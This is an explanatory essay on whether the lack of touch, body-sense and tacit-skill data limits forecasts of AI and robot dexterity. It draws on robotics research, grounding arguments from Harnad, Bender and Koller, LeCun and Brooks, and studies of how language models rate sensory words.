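# Missing kinds of data (touch, body sense, tacit skill) as a limit in AI capability forecasts

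## What text and video record, and what they leave out

Most of today's AI models learn from existing digital material, such as web pages, books, computer code, photographs, sound recordings and video. This material contains a great deal about how the physical world looks and what people have written about it, but very little about how it feels to handle, such as how hard a hand squeezes or when a glass begins to slip. Forecasters disagree about how much this matters. Some expect skills such as fine assembly or bench work in a biology laboratory to stay beyond AI until somebody records the missing sensations in large amounts. Others expect models to infer these sensations from visual data or do without them.

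A *modality* is a kind of data, distinguished from others by what it records. Text, still images, sound and touch are all modalities. *Tactile sensing* measures pressure, shear, slip and vibration at the skin or fingertip. *Proprioception* is the sense of where one's limbs are and how hard the muscles pull, which lets a person find their nose with their eyes shut. A robot's version consists of joint angles and joint torques (twisting forces).

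### How models learn from text, images and video

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, begins as a network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed it text in short pieces, called tokens, and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict. For the next stage, post-training, the company used instruction data and records of which answers people prefer, along with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

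A language model takes in pictures and sounds through an encoder, an added neural network that turns them into lists of numbers the model can process alongside its text tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the report on an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes an existing language model with one encoder attached for vision and another for audio. The model receives video as a series of still frames, and a compression step halves the number of tokens they take up.

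This design can accommodate touch, since anything a sensor can turn into numbers could have its own encoder. The problem is the supply of data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes text, image, audio and video data and leaves the row for other modalities blank. The blank row doesn't prove that Google used no other kinds of data, but it is what one would expect from a company that gathers most of its data from the web.

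### From a chatbot to a robot

A chatbot takes in words, and often pictures, and produces words, while a *vision-language-action model* takes in a camera image and an instruction and produces movements for a robot. Google DeepMind introduced this type of model in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). Carolina Parada, who leads robotics there, told the magazine that if someone says "I'm thirsty," the model can infer that the person probably wants a drink and generate the steps for finding one and picking it up. Three years earlier, she said, programmers would have had to code such a sequence by hand.

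Vision-language-action models and chatbots have much in common internally. *Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the usual parts as a visual encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. According to *FORTH* (2026), vision-language-action models owe their scale to the pretrained network, not to robot data, and the robot-specific part, which turns the network's output into commands, is light enough to adapt on a single graphics chip. A vision-language-action model therefore gets most of what it has learned about the world from the same images and text as a chatbot. It also learns from robot demonstrations, which a person often supplies by *teleoperation*, steering the robot from a distance while a computer logs the movements.

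Parada acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that the models trained on those logs basically learn to move between defined poses. Some tasks also require control of force. To write on a whiteboard, for example, a robot arm has to press the marker evenly while keeping the lines straight. For more than forty years, engineers have programmed arms to do this by behaving as if they had a spring attached, soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. An arm that follows positions alone will draw in the air or crush the marker's tip if it misjudges the distance to the board by a few millimetres. The roboticist Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, said that many of the signals needed for intelligent force control are absent from video and human demonstrations.

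The text labels in robot data have the same gap. *TaF-VLA* (2026) points out that labels in standard robot datasets are usually instructions like "pick up the cup" and seldom ones like "make a gentle press", and it describes ordinary vision-language-action models as in effect "force-blind". That paper presents a model with touch added, so its case is stronger if the gap looks wide. But *Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models* also makes the narrower observation that most such models use sight and language and few use touch, and Parada's account from inside a leading laboratory agrees.

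### Which physical signals reach the web

Cameras measure light and microphones measure vibrations in the air, so they can record the effects of force but not force itself. *OPENTOUCH* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that those effects can be hard to see. Its participants handled everyday objects while wearing camera glasses and a glove with 169 pressure-sensing points. In one sequence, a hand rests on a chair and its pose barely changes over three successive frames. Only the glove data show that by the third frame the hand is pushing hard enough to move the chair. In another sequence, a middle finger double-clicks a button, a motion so slight that even a hand-position tracker may miss it.

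Video does carry information about touch, however. Song and colleagues also trained a model to match video clips with the touch recordings made at the same moment. Given a clip, the model ranked the right recording first about 7% of the time, roughly a hundred times the 0.07% expected by chance, and placed it in the top ten about 40% of the time. Choosing among existing recordings is easier than estimating a force in newtons.

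Research on touch and video varies in emphasis. *TouchSight* (2026) assumes that *egocentric video*, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task, implicitly encodes much about contact, and tries to recover touch from it. *EgoTac* (2026) has the same aim, and uses gloves that record 132 force channels per hand to provide the true values a model learns from. *A2I-VLA* (2026), however, holds that sight alone cannot reliably supply force and touch information. These positions are compatible, because video can contain enough information about touch for a rough estimate but too little for a delicate job.

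The table sorts some common signals on that basis. "Directly" means ordinary web files contain the measurement itself. "Indirectly" means they contain pictures, sounds or figures from which someone might estimate it. "Not at all" means the web contains only descriptions of the sensation in words.

| Signal | What measures it | Does the web record it? | What a model has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
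| Sound of contact | Microphone | Directly | Knocks, scrapes, the rising note of a filling glass |
| Limb and joint position | Motion-tracking glove; angle sensors in a robot's joints | Indirectly | The visible limb, until it leaves the frame or something blocks the view |
| Grip force | Pressure sensors on the hand or gripper | Indirectly | Dented skin, bending objects, things that start to move |
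| Slip | Vibration or shear sensors at the fingertip | Indirectly, and late | Movement large enough for a camera to catch |
| Joint torque | Sensors in the joint, or the current that a motor draws | Indirectly | How fast a load rises; signs of strain |
| Temperature | Thermometer | Indirectly | Written readings, steam, a red glow |
| Give of living tissue | Force sensor in the hand or tool | Indirectly | How far the tissue visibly deforms |
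| Feel of a reagent, such as grit or stickiness under a spatula | Force and vibration sensors in the hand or tool | Not at all | Adjectives in a protocol |
| Smell | Chemical sensor | Not at all | Descriptions and comparisons |

The conclusions about temperature, tissue, reagents and smell are based on what cameras and microphones can measure, not on a count of web content. Images may not capture even limb position. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that pictures of people doing things do not give the detailed motions they perform, because getting from a flat image to three dimensions is generally very hard.

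Force and tactile sensors also record different things. *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey by Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), treats force sensing as a summary of the whole load, such as the three forces and three twisting forces that act at a robot's wrist. Tactile sensing gives local detail, such as where the contact lies, how pressure spreads across it, and whether the surface is rough. A wrist sensor can register the weight of a cup but give little information about which finger is losing its hold.

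The survey also points out that touch readings depend on what the hand is doing, which affects how such data can be collected. The same object gives different readings when the pressure, speed or direction of movement changes, and some properties show up only with the right movement, as when someone rubs cloth to judge its weave. A touch recording of a cup is partly a record of one hand's movements, made with one type of sensor, so it is harder to reuse than a photograph, which is useful whoever took it and for whatever purpose.

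### Tacit knowledge and Moravec's paradox

Some knowledge is missing from text because nobody could have written it down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle or kneading dough. A laboratory worker who has done a procedure two hundred times may know from the resistance of a plunger that something has gone wrong, yet be unable to write an instruction that would let a newcomer notice it.

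Tacit knowledge and missing modalities are overlapping but distinct problems, because a skill that people cannot explain can still leave a full record. People cannot explain how they recognise a friend's face, but machines learned to recognise faces from photographs labelled with names. The photographs record what the eye receives, and the labels record whose face it is. A skill is a greater concern for forecasters when people cannot describe it and it also depends on a signal nobody recorded.

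The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This contrast, known as *Moravec's paradox*, is the best-known generalisation about which tasks are hard for machines. Moravec argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and fail to notice how intricate they are. Abstract reasoning, in his account, is recent and seems hard only because people are bad at it.

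Moravec's paradox is weaker as a forecasting tool than its fame suggests. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims only that difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, goes further and argues that nobody has ever tested the claim. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting and set them aside, so the tasks that remain will show the paradox whether or not it holds in general.

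Narayanan's best counterexample to Moravec's paradox is vision. People once cited vision as a case of the paradox, but around 2012 deep learning on graphics chips brought a sudden jump in object recognition. Anyone who had treated the paradox as a law would have failed to predict it. The example is weaker evidence about touch, because the web was already full of photographs by 2012, so the data were available once the method and the chips were ready. No comparable stock of touch data exists. This is a reason for pessimism about dexterity that doesn't depend on an argument from evolution, and it would disappear if somebody collected the data.

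### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can describe different situations. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, distinguishes three and credits the division to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of *quantity* means that a developer has the right sort of data but wants more of it, such as more encyclopedia articles. A shortage of *quality* means that the data show the right skill done badly. The developer can fix this by adding better examples, such as worked solutions by expert mathematicians, or by filtering out the worst material. *Data coverage* is whether the dataset contains any examples of a given skill. Forethought's examples of skills that can lack coverage are operating factory machines and building a financial model in a spreadsheet. In the spreadsheet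 case, the existing data show only finished spreadsheets, not the steps taken to build them.

A missing modality is a gap in coverage. Another million hours of cooking video would add kitchens, cooks and recipes, but still wouldn't measure how hard anyone pressed on the knife. The spreadsheet case is the closer of the two parallels, because the record there also shows the result of a skill and omits part of its exercise. Coverage can also fail when no modality is missing, as with a factory procedure that nobody has filmed, which an ordinary camera would fix.

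Some touch data now exist, but they are very scarce and patchy. The dataset from Song and colleagues holds 5.1 hours of video synchronised with touch and hand position. *TouchSight* draws on 500 hours of touch recordings from the full palm, though all come from a fixed set-up in which every hand wears a similar glove. A developer who wants data on the feel of a wet pipette or a stripped screw may still find none. The problem is now one of quantity, and money and time have usually relieved shortages of that kind.

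### What "limit" can mean

When an expert says that the lack of touch data limits what AI can do, they can mean several things, which lead to different forecasts. Parada says, for example, that a person opening a tight bottle feels the forces working against their hand.

On the strictest reading, the missing data is a *hard limit*, meaning that no amount of training on text and video would give a robot the skill, whatever the size of the model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes roughly this view of touch and human-like dexterity. If this view is right, bigger models trained on the same material should stop improving at the task well short of human skill, and adding touch data should clearly help.

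The capability may instead be possible but delayed until somebody collects the data. The forecast then depends on how fast people can record touch and on *sample efficiency*, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The delay could last decades if robots need as much touch data as chatbots needed text, but it could be short if robots come to learn from about as much practice as a person does, as Forethought expects later systems to do.

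The missing data may also turn out to be unnecessary. A model might estimate forces well enough from video, or a robot might work around the problem. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that one workaround is to move slowly. A robot that moves a chair slowly can control where the chair ends up through position alone, which largely removes the force problem but makes the task take longer. Parada said her team had been surprised by "how far you can push it, without any other sensing", although she thought that even an internet-sized supply of position data would very likely leave more work to do. Kuindersma granted that many useful tasks do not require force control, but insisted that no useful autonomous humanoid would ever run on position alone.

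The first two readings are easy to confuse, and both can be true of the same task. "No model trained only on video will open this bottle" is about a training method, while "No robot will open this bottle before 2035" is about a date. The second follows from the first only if we also assume that people will be slow to gather the missing data. Whether these claims are true can also depend on whether the object is a bottle or a wine glass, and on whether the robot can work slowly or must keep up with a production line.

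## Arguments about whether the unrecorded senses can be inferred

The claim that no amount of video could teach a robot to open a tight bottle assumes that the forces needed cannot be inferred from the video. Philosophers and linguists had a similar dispute about words before anyone tried to train robots on web video, and they stated their premises more carefully than most people do when discussing robots.

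### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on what they know of the world, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language never could. Harnad's premises are that symbols get their meaning from something other than symbols, and that a purely symbolic program contains only symbols. It follows that a human reader supplies any meaning the program's symbols have.

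*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his argument only at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he was hopeful about a solution. He proposed that a neural network should learn to pick out categories such as "horse" from sensory input, and that words should then be attached to those categories. Further words could be built from the first ones. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. In the same way, a model that has seen many wet glasses slide might learn a good deal about "slippery" without touching one.

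Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), brought the problem to language models. In their story, two English speakers on separate islands chat by telegraph, and an octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at statistics that it can eventually cut the cable and take one speaker's place. Small talk goes well. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only offer vague praise, because it doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. The argument behind the story is this:

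1. Meaning is a link between an expression and something outside language, such as what the speaker wants to get across.
2. A model that only predicts text receives the expressions and never the other end of the link.
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to reconstruct the link.
4. Therefore no such model can learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Replace "meaning" with "grip force" and "text" with "video", and this becomes the hard-limit claim about touch.

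The premise that expressions contain too little information has held up worst since 2020. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives sensible advice. It was trained on far more text than two islanders' chat, and people have written about bears, sticks and ropes from so many angles that their writing contains a great deal of information about how these things behave.

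Bender and Koller also imagined a model that learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs, and then has to answer questions about a picture. They considered this test patently unfair, given the training data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) describes a benchmark close to this, which starts with one model trained on images and another trained on text. A program then tries to match points in the two models' internal representations by shape alone, without any captioned pictures. With ordinary language models, the program's first five guesses included the right label for at most 56% of images from 100 categories, compared with 5% by chance. Balestriero and LeCun's own text model reached 64%, though it had learned from pairs of texts describing the same scene, which gave it some indirect information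 about pictures. Naming a category is also easier than answering Bender and Koller's sample question, how many dogs in a photograph are jumping.

Two of Bender and Koller's concessions matter more for forecasting than their octopus thought experiment does. First, they accept that a model could learn meaning from text that comes with other evidence, to the extent that the evidence captures it. Their example is computer code published with unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. Web data are full of such evidence, including captions beside photographs. Second, they consider what would follow if programs that had never seen paired sentences learned to translate as well as programs that had. They say one possibility is that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A forecaster can accept this, because a forecast that a robot will carry the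 glass across the room can come true whether or not the robot understands slipperiness.

### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun, the second author of the paper on matching images and text, was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. His best-known argument against learning from text alone compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount a language model is trained on. He gave it in 2024 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, about 10^15 bytes have reached the child's visual cortex. A large language model's training text came to about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The child has therefore received about fifty times as much data. LeCun concluded that most of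 what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that language carries too little information to replace this.

LeCun has since revised both figures. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the optic nerve at about one megabyte a second and the training text at about 10^14 bytes, which makes the two totals roughly equal and the fiftyfold gap out of date. He made the same comparison on stage in Paris in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His conclusion has not changed, so it probably never depended on the gap. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as saying, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text."

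LeCun's argument assumes that knowledge grows with the number of bytes received. Fridman objected at the time that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may carry much more than a byte of vision. Children born blind are a more direct test. They receive almost none of LeCun's 10^15 bytes, yet they learn to talk and reason well, and even know a good deal about colour. Raw bandwidth is therefore a poor measure of what a learner needs. But blind children still have touch, hearing and a body to move around in, so their case is not evidence about whether a learner needs touch.

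*AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high estimate of 105 million words heard by a child by age four, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. LeCun's 10^13 tokens are about a hundred thousand times more. Children may learn from so few words because their other senses fill in the rest, or because they are better learners, and counting bytes can't show which explanation is right. The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts, since the first implies that AI needs new kinds of data and the second that it needs new algorithms.

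LeCun's views offer little support for the claim that touch is indispensable. He spent years on video prediction because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything", as he says in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). His complaint is about text and models that try to predict every detail of their visual input.

### Brooks's missing front end

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks makes an argument about touch, discussing companies such as Figure and Tesla that planned to teach humanoid robots manual skills from video of people at work. He accepts that language models succeeded without the grounding in the world that researchers, himself included, had expected them to need, and that learning from bulk data transformed speech recognition and image labelling. He focuses on how engineers had processed the data before the systems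 learned from it.

A typical speech system samples the sound about 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls on a wire without making them unintelligible. Image systems arrange the camera's stream of numbers back into a grid and feed it to a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. That design goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start from text that a program has cut into about 50,000 kinds of token, and writing is itself an old technology for reaching people who are somewhere else. Brooks's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

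1. Learning from bulk data worked for speech, images and text because engineers first put each signal into a form that preserved what mattered.
2. They could do this because people already had ways to record these signals and replay them to others.
3. People have no such tradition for touch. Nobody can capture it, store it, send it and play it back.
4. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
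5. Therefore robots will not become dexterous by learning from video of moving hands.

Brooks cites physiology as evidence that handling objects depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, plus muscle and tendon sensors for proprioception. By LeCun's method of counting, this is small next to the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres. Yet in a film that Brooks cites, a woman with numbed fingertips takes four times as long to light a match. The byte count is therefore too low a measure of how much touch matters for handling objects, as well as too high a measure of how much sight matters for learning language.

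Brooks questions what robots learn as well as the data they learn from. Most learn to map current sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

Brooks's claim about engineered processing is the weakest part of his argument. Many vision systems no longer use convolutional networks. They cut a picture into small squares, which the network processes much as a language model processes words, and the network learns for itself which patterns matter. LeCun and Manyika also discuss this method. LeCun thinks it works badly for predicting the next frames of a video, but his own alternative also relies on an encoder that learns its own representation. Brooks could reply that somebody still chose the grid and the squares, but engineers could make similar choices for the readings from a touch-sensing glove.

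However, a learned encoder still needs recordings to learn from, and Brooks's argument is well supported on this point. Replaying a signal also lets people check what a recording has preserved. If a listener understands a compressed phone call, the compression kept everything needed to understand speech. Touch recordings can't be checked this way because nobody can play one into another person's hand.

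Teleoperation can substitute for this check, though Brooks doesn't describe it that way. If an operator can do a job through the robot, then the signals that reach the operator are enough for the job, at least for a human brain. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says operators have no sense of touch through the robot, get no good force information at the wrists, and work to a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. They can still fold towels and T-shirts because they can see whether the grasp is good. A job that skilled operators keep failing at is more likely to need touch, provided poor finger control isn't the cause. Brooks also describes a device from Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers and feel some force in return, while sensors on the robot hand record each contact,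 a modest start on the tradition of recording touch that Brooks finds missing.

### A glass that looks the same on film

A small calculation shows what a camera can miss. Two fingertips hold a glass with a mass of 0.3 kg, pressing from opposite sides with a force N each. Friction at each fingertip can support a weight of at most μN, where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the two surfaces grip each other. Together the fingertips have to support the weight of the glass, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. So 2μN must be at least mg, which gives

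N ≥ mg / (2μ).

The glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons to hold it. If the glass is greasy and μ falls to 0.2, each finger has to press with at least 7.4 newtons, two and a half times as much. The video may look the same in both cases, showing a still hand around a still glass.

The film still sets some bounds on the force, since the fingers must be pressing hard enough to hold the glass but not hard enough to break it. A close-up might show how far the fingertips flatten, or a sheen of grease, and a longer film might show the glass slipping. Text also helps, since physics textbooks give the formula and reference tables list the friction between common materials. People make similar estimates. Brooks cites work by the physiologist Roland Johansson on how people judge an object's material by eye, predict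 the force they will need, and quickly correct any error.

A robot can also learn how hard to grip a glass by trial and error. It can close its fingers gently, lift a little, and squeeze harder if the glass slides. A camera can detect a slow slide, and the current drawn by the motors gives a rough measure of force. This method collects new data instead of inferring touch from old video, but it doesn't need an archive of human touch. It is better suited to objects that can be replaced, such as a tumbler, than to a patient's only blood sample.

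Often the robot doesn't need to know the force. A squeeze of 8 newtons holds a sturdy glass whether it is dry or greasy, so the robot doesn't need to know the friction either. But the object might instead be a thin plastic cup, filled to the same weight, that buckles at 5 newtons. A dry plastic cup needs between 2.9 and 5 newtons, and a greasy glass needs at least 7.4, so no single squeeze works for both. A robot that can't tell them apart will sometimes crush the cup or drop the glass.

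The general condition is that a missing signal matters only if it carries information about the right action that the available signals lack. In the notation of information theory this is

I(A; T | S) > 0,

where A is the right action, T is the touch signal and S is everything else the robot has to go on, including what it has read and what it has just tried. The left-hand side measures how much T reduces uncertainty about A for a learner that already has S. If it is zero, touch adds nothing, however rich the sensation. If it is above zero, touch may still be dispensable, as with the sturdy glass, where the smallest sufficient force depends on friction but a much larger one does no harm. The cases to worry about are those with narrow margins, where different hidden conditions call for different actions.

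Brooks argues for a hard limit, writing that visual data "alone can't possibly be enough" to work out how to be dexterous. The 17,000 touch receptors he cites show that touch is rich. But whether other data can replace touch depends on the task, and "dexterity" covers thousands of tasks with very different margins for error.

### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

Some researchers have suggested that the kind of data matters less as models grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared image models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the other pictures that the image model represented most similarly, then did the same for the captions with the language model.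 They scored each pair of models by the average overlap between the two sets, from 0 to 1. Better language models had higher overlap with the image models.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Imagine a world made of separate events that a learner can observe as pixels, words, forces or torques. Certain learners that compare examples end up representing how much more often two events a and b occur together than chance would predict:

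K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If events and recordings correspond one to one, switching from pixels to forces only relabels the events. The values of K stay the same, so learners trained on either one arrive at the same representation.

The glass example violates that condition, because a dry glass and a greasy one produce the same film. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch can convey shape but not colour, and that models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. They suggest that the amount of information two signals share limits how closely the models can agree. They also reported that robotics had yet to show the same convergence, and that their best score for language and vision was only 0.16.

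Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity measures score bigger networks higher even when there is no real relationship. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairings between examples and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

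Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement between image and language models about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, two models may have the same nearest neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. With 15 million pictures, the overlap for one image-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap for pairs using the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In one example, the image model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

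Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models when ability is measured by reasoning tests. But Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues as long as the captions are clean and informative. Both groups found that agreement between vision and language remains well below agreement within either one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that what two models reliably share depends on what each was trained to do.

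Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis, which is the best recent result in its favor. They showed that models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if each learns by matching two observations of the same scene. Their text model, which has 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.184 when its representations were compared with those of a leading vision model. A language model 660 times larger scored 0.154. The proof assumes that each observation determines the state of the world, but a film of a greasy glass does not determine how slippery the glass is.

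If the hypothesis held for touch, it would reduce the need for touch data but not remove it. In Balestriero and LeCun's idealised setting, aligning two representations of k numbers each takes only k matched examples, so a few hundred moments of paired film and touch might be enough. But training the touch model in the first place would still require touch recordings. Huh and colleagues similarly note that people born blind who later gain sight can't immediately recognise by eye the shapes they know by hand, but quickly learn to.

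Image and language models agree best on broad categories and less well on differences within a category. This is a problem for robots, because a dry glass and a greasy glass belong to the same category, but a robot must squeeze them with different force.

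## Tests of what language models know about senses they lack

Psychologists have long asked people to rate words by the sensations they bring to mind. Comparing these ratings with a language model's answers to the same questions gives a rough measure of how much a learner can learn from text about touch, taste or colour.

### Ratings of touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with people on about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500, and covered 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant a word is, involve no particular sense or body part. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through a given sense, including touch, and the other five measure how strongly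 they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the hand. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. When the models replied that they had no body, the researchers changed the question to how strongly "human beings" experience each word.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people's ratings as closely as people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the models fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory dimensions, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement.

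GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the senses and movement, including those on touch and on actions of the hand and arm. On those two dimensions, it agreed with individual people more closely than people agreed with one another. Its correlation with the average human rating was 0.76 for touch, where 1 means it ranked the words in the same order and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was only 0.64 for emotional arousal, which involves no particular sense. Agreement with individuals is a lenient test, because a rater who always gives the typical answer will agree with most people better than they agree with each other, but the other three models still clearly failed it on touch.

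Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions that human raters associate with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. Touch is one of these dimensions, since people can usually see the things they can feel. However, the association accounted for only 26% of the variation in improvement from PaLM to Gemini, and Gemini matched people poorly on touch despite its training on images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may explain much of the improvement. In a similar comparison, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 gave more human-like ratings than the newer GPT-4o, though neither agreed with people as closely as people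 agree with each other.

Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be a weak point because people rarely write about it, or because nobody can learn it without a body. An experiment in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which explanation is right. It gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model, extra training on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. The correlation between the model's touch ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved the model's match with English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

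The model probably already had much of the information it needed, because the few thousand ratings it was trained on contain very little about how the world feels. It may also have learned from them how people use a rating scale. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers instead, it did no better than before on 5 of the 11 sensory and motor dimensions. A low score in a rating study is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

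High scores can also mislead. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts, and found that their lists differed greatly and consistently from people's. Ratings also test very little. A model could correctly rate both wool and sandpaper as things people know by touch, despite being unable to identify which is rougher.

### Colour, pitch and taste

Comparing sensations is a harder test. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or flavours are, from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. They averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

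| What the models compared | Items | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For pitch and consonants, GPT-4's judgments matched people's about as well as one half of the human group matched the other. The models also judged tones an octave apart to be unusually similar, as Western listeners do. GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute that advantage to richer text rather than images. This is a second reason to doubt that images explain GPT-4's ratings of touch.

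The colour result is an optimistic guide to touch, which the study did not include. The models received each colour as a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use to set the amounts of red, green and blue. This code measures the colour, and people widely use it to discuss colours on the web. The feel of wool has no everyday code. Flavours have only names, such as "quinine" or "salt-substitute", and the models' judgements of them agreed much less with people's.

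The models had also learned how people talk about colour. When GPT-4 was given the same codes with a prompt in Russian, it separated light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do. Abdou and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* that earlier text models had captured part of the structure of colour. They thought a complete match was unlikely, because much besides perception shapes how people use colour words.

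### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind are the closest human comparison to a model that has only read about a sense. They learn about colour mainly from what others say. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and many can reason about why things have the colours they do. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age share the sighted intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

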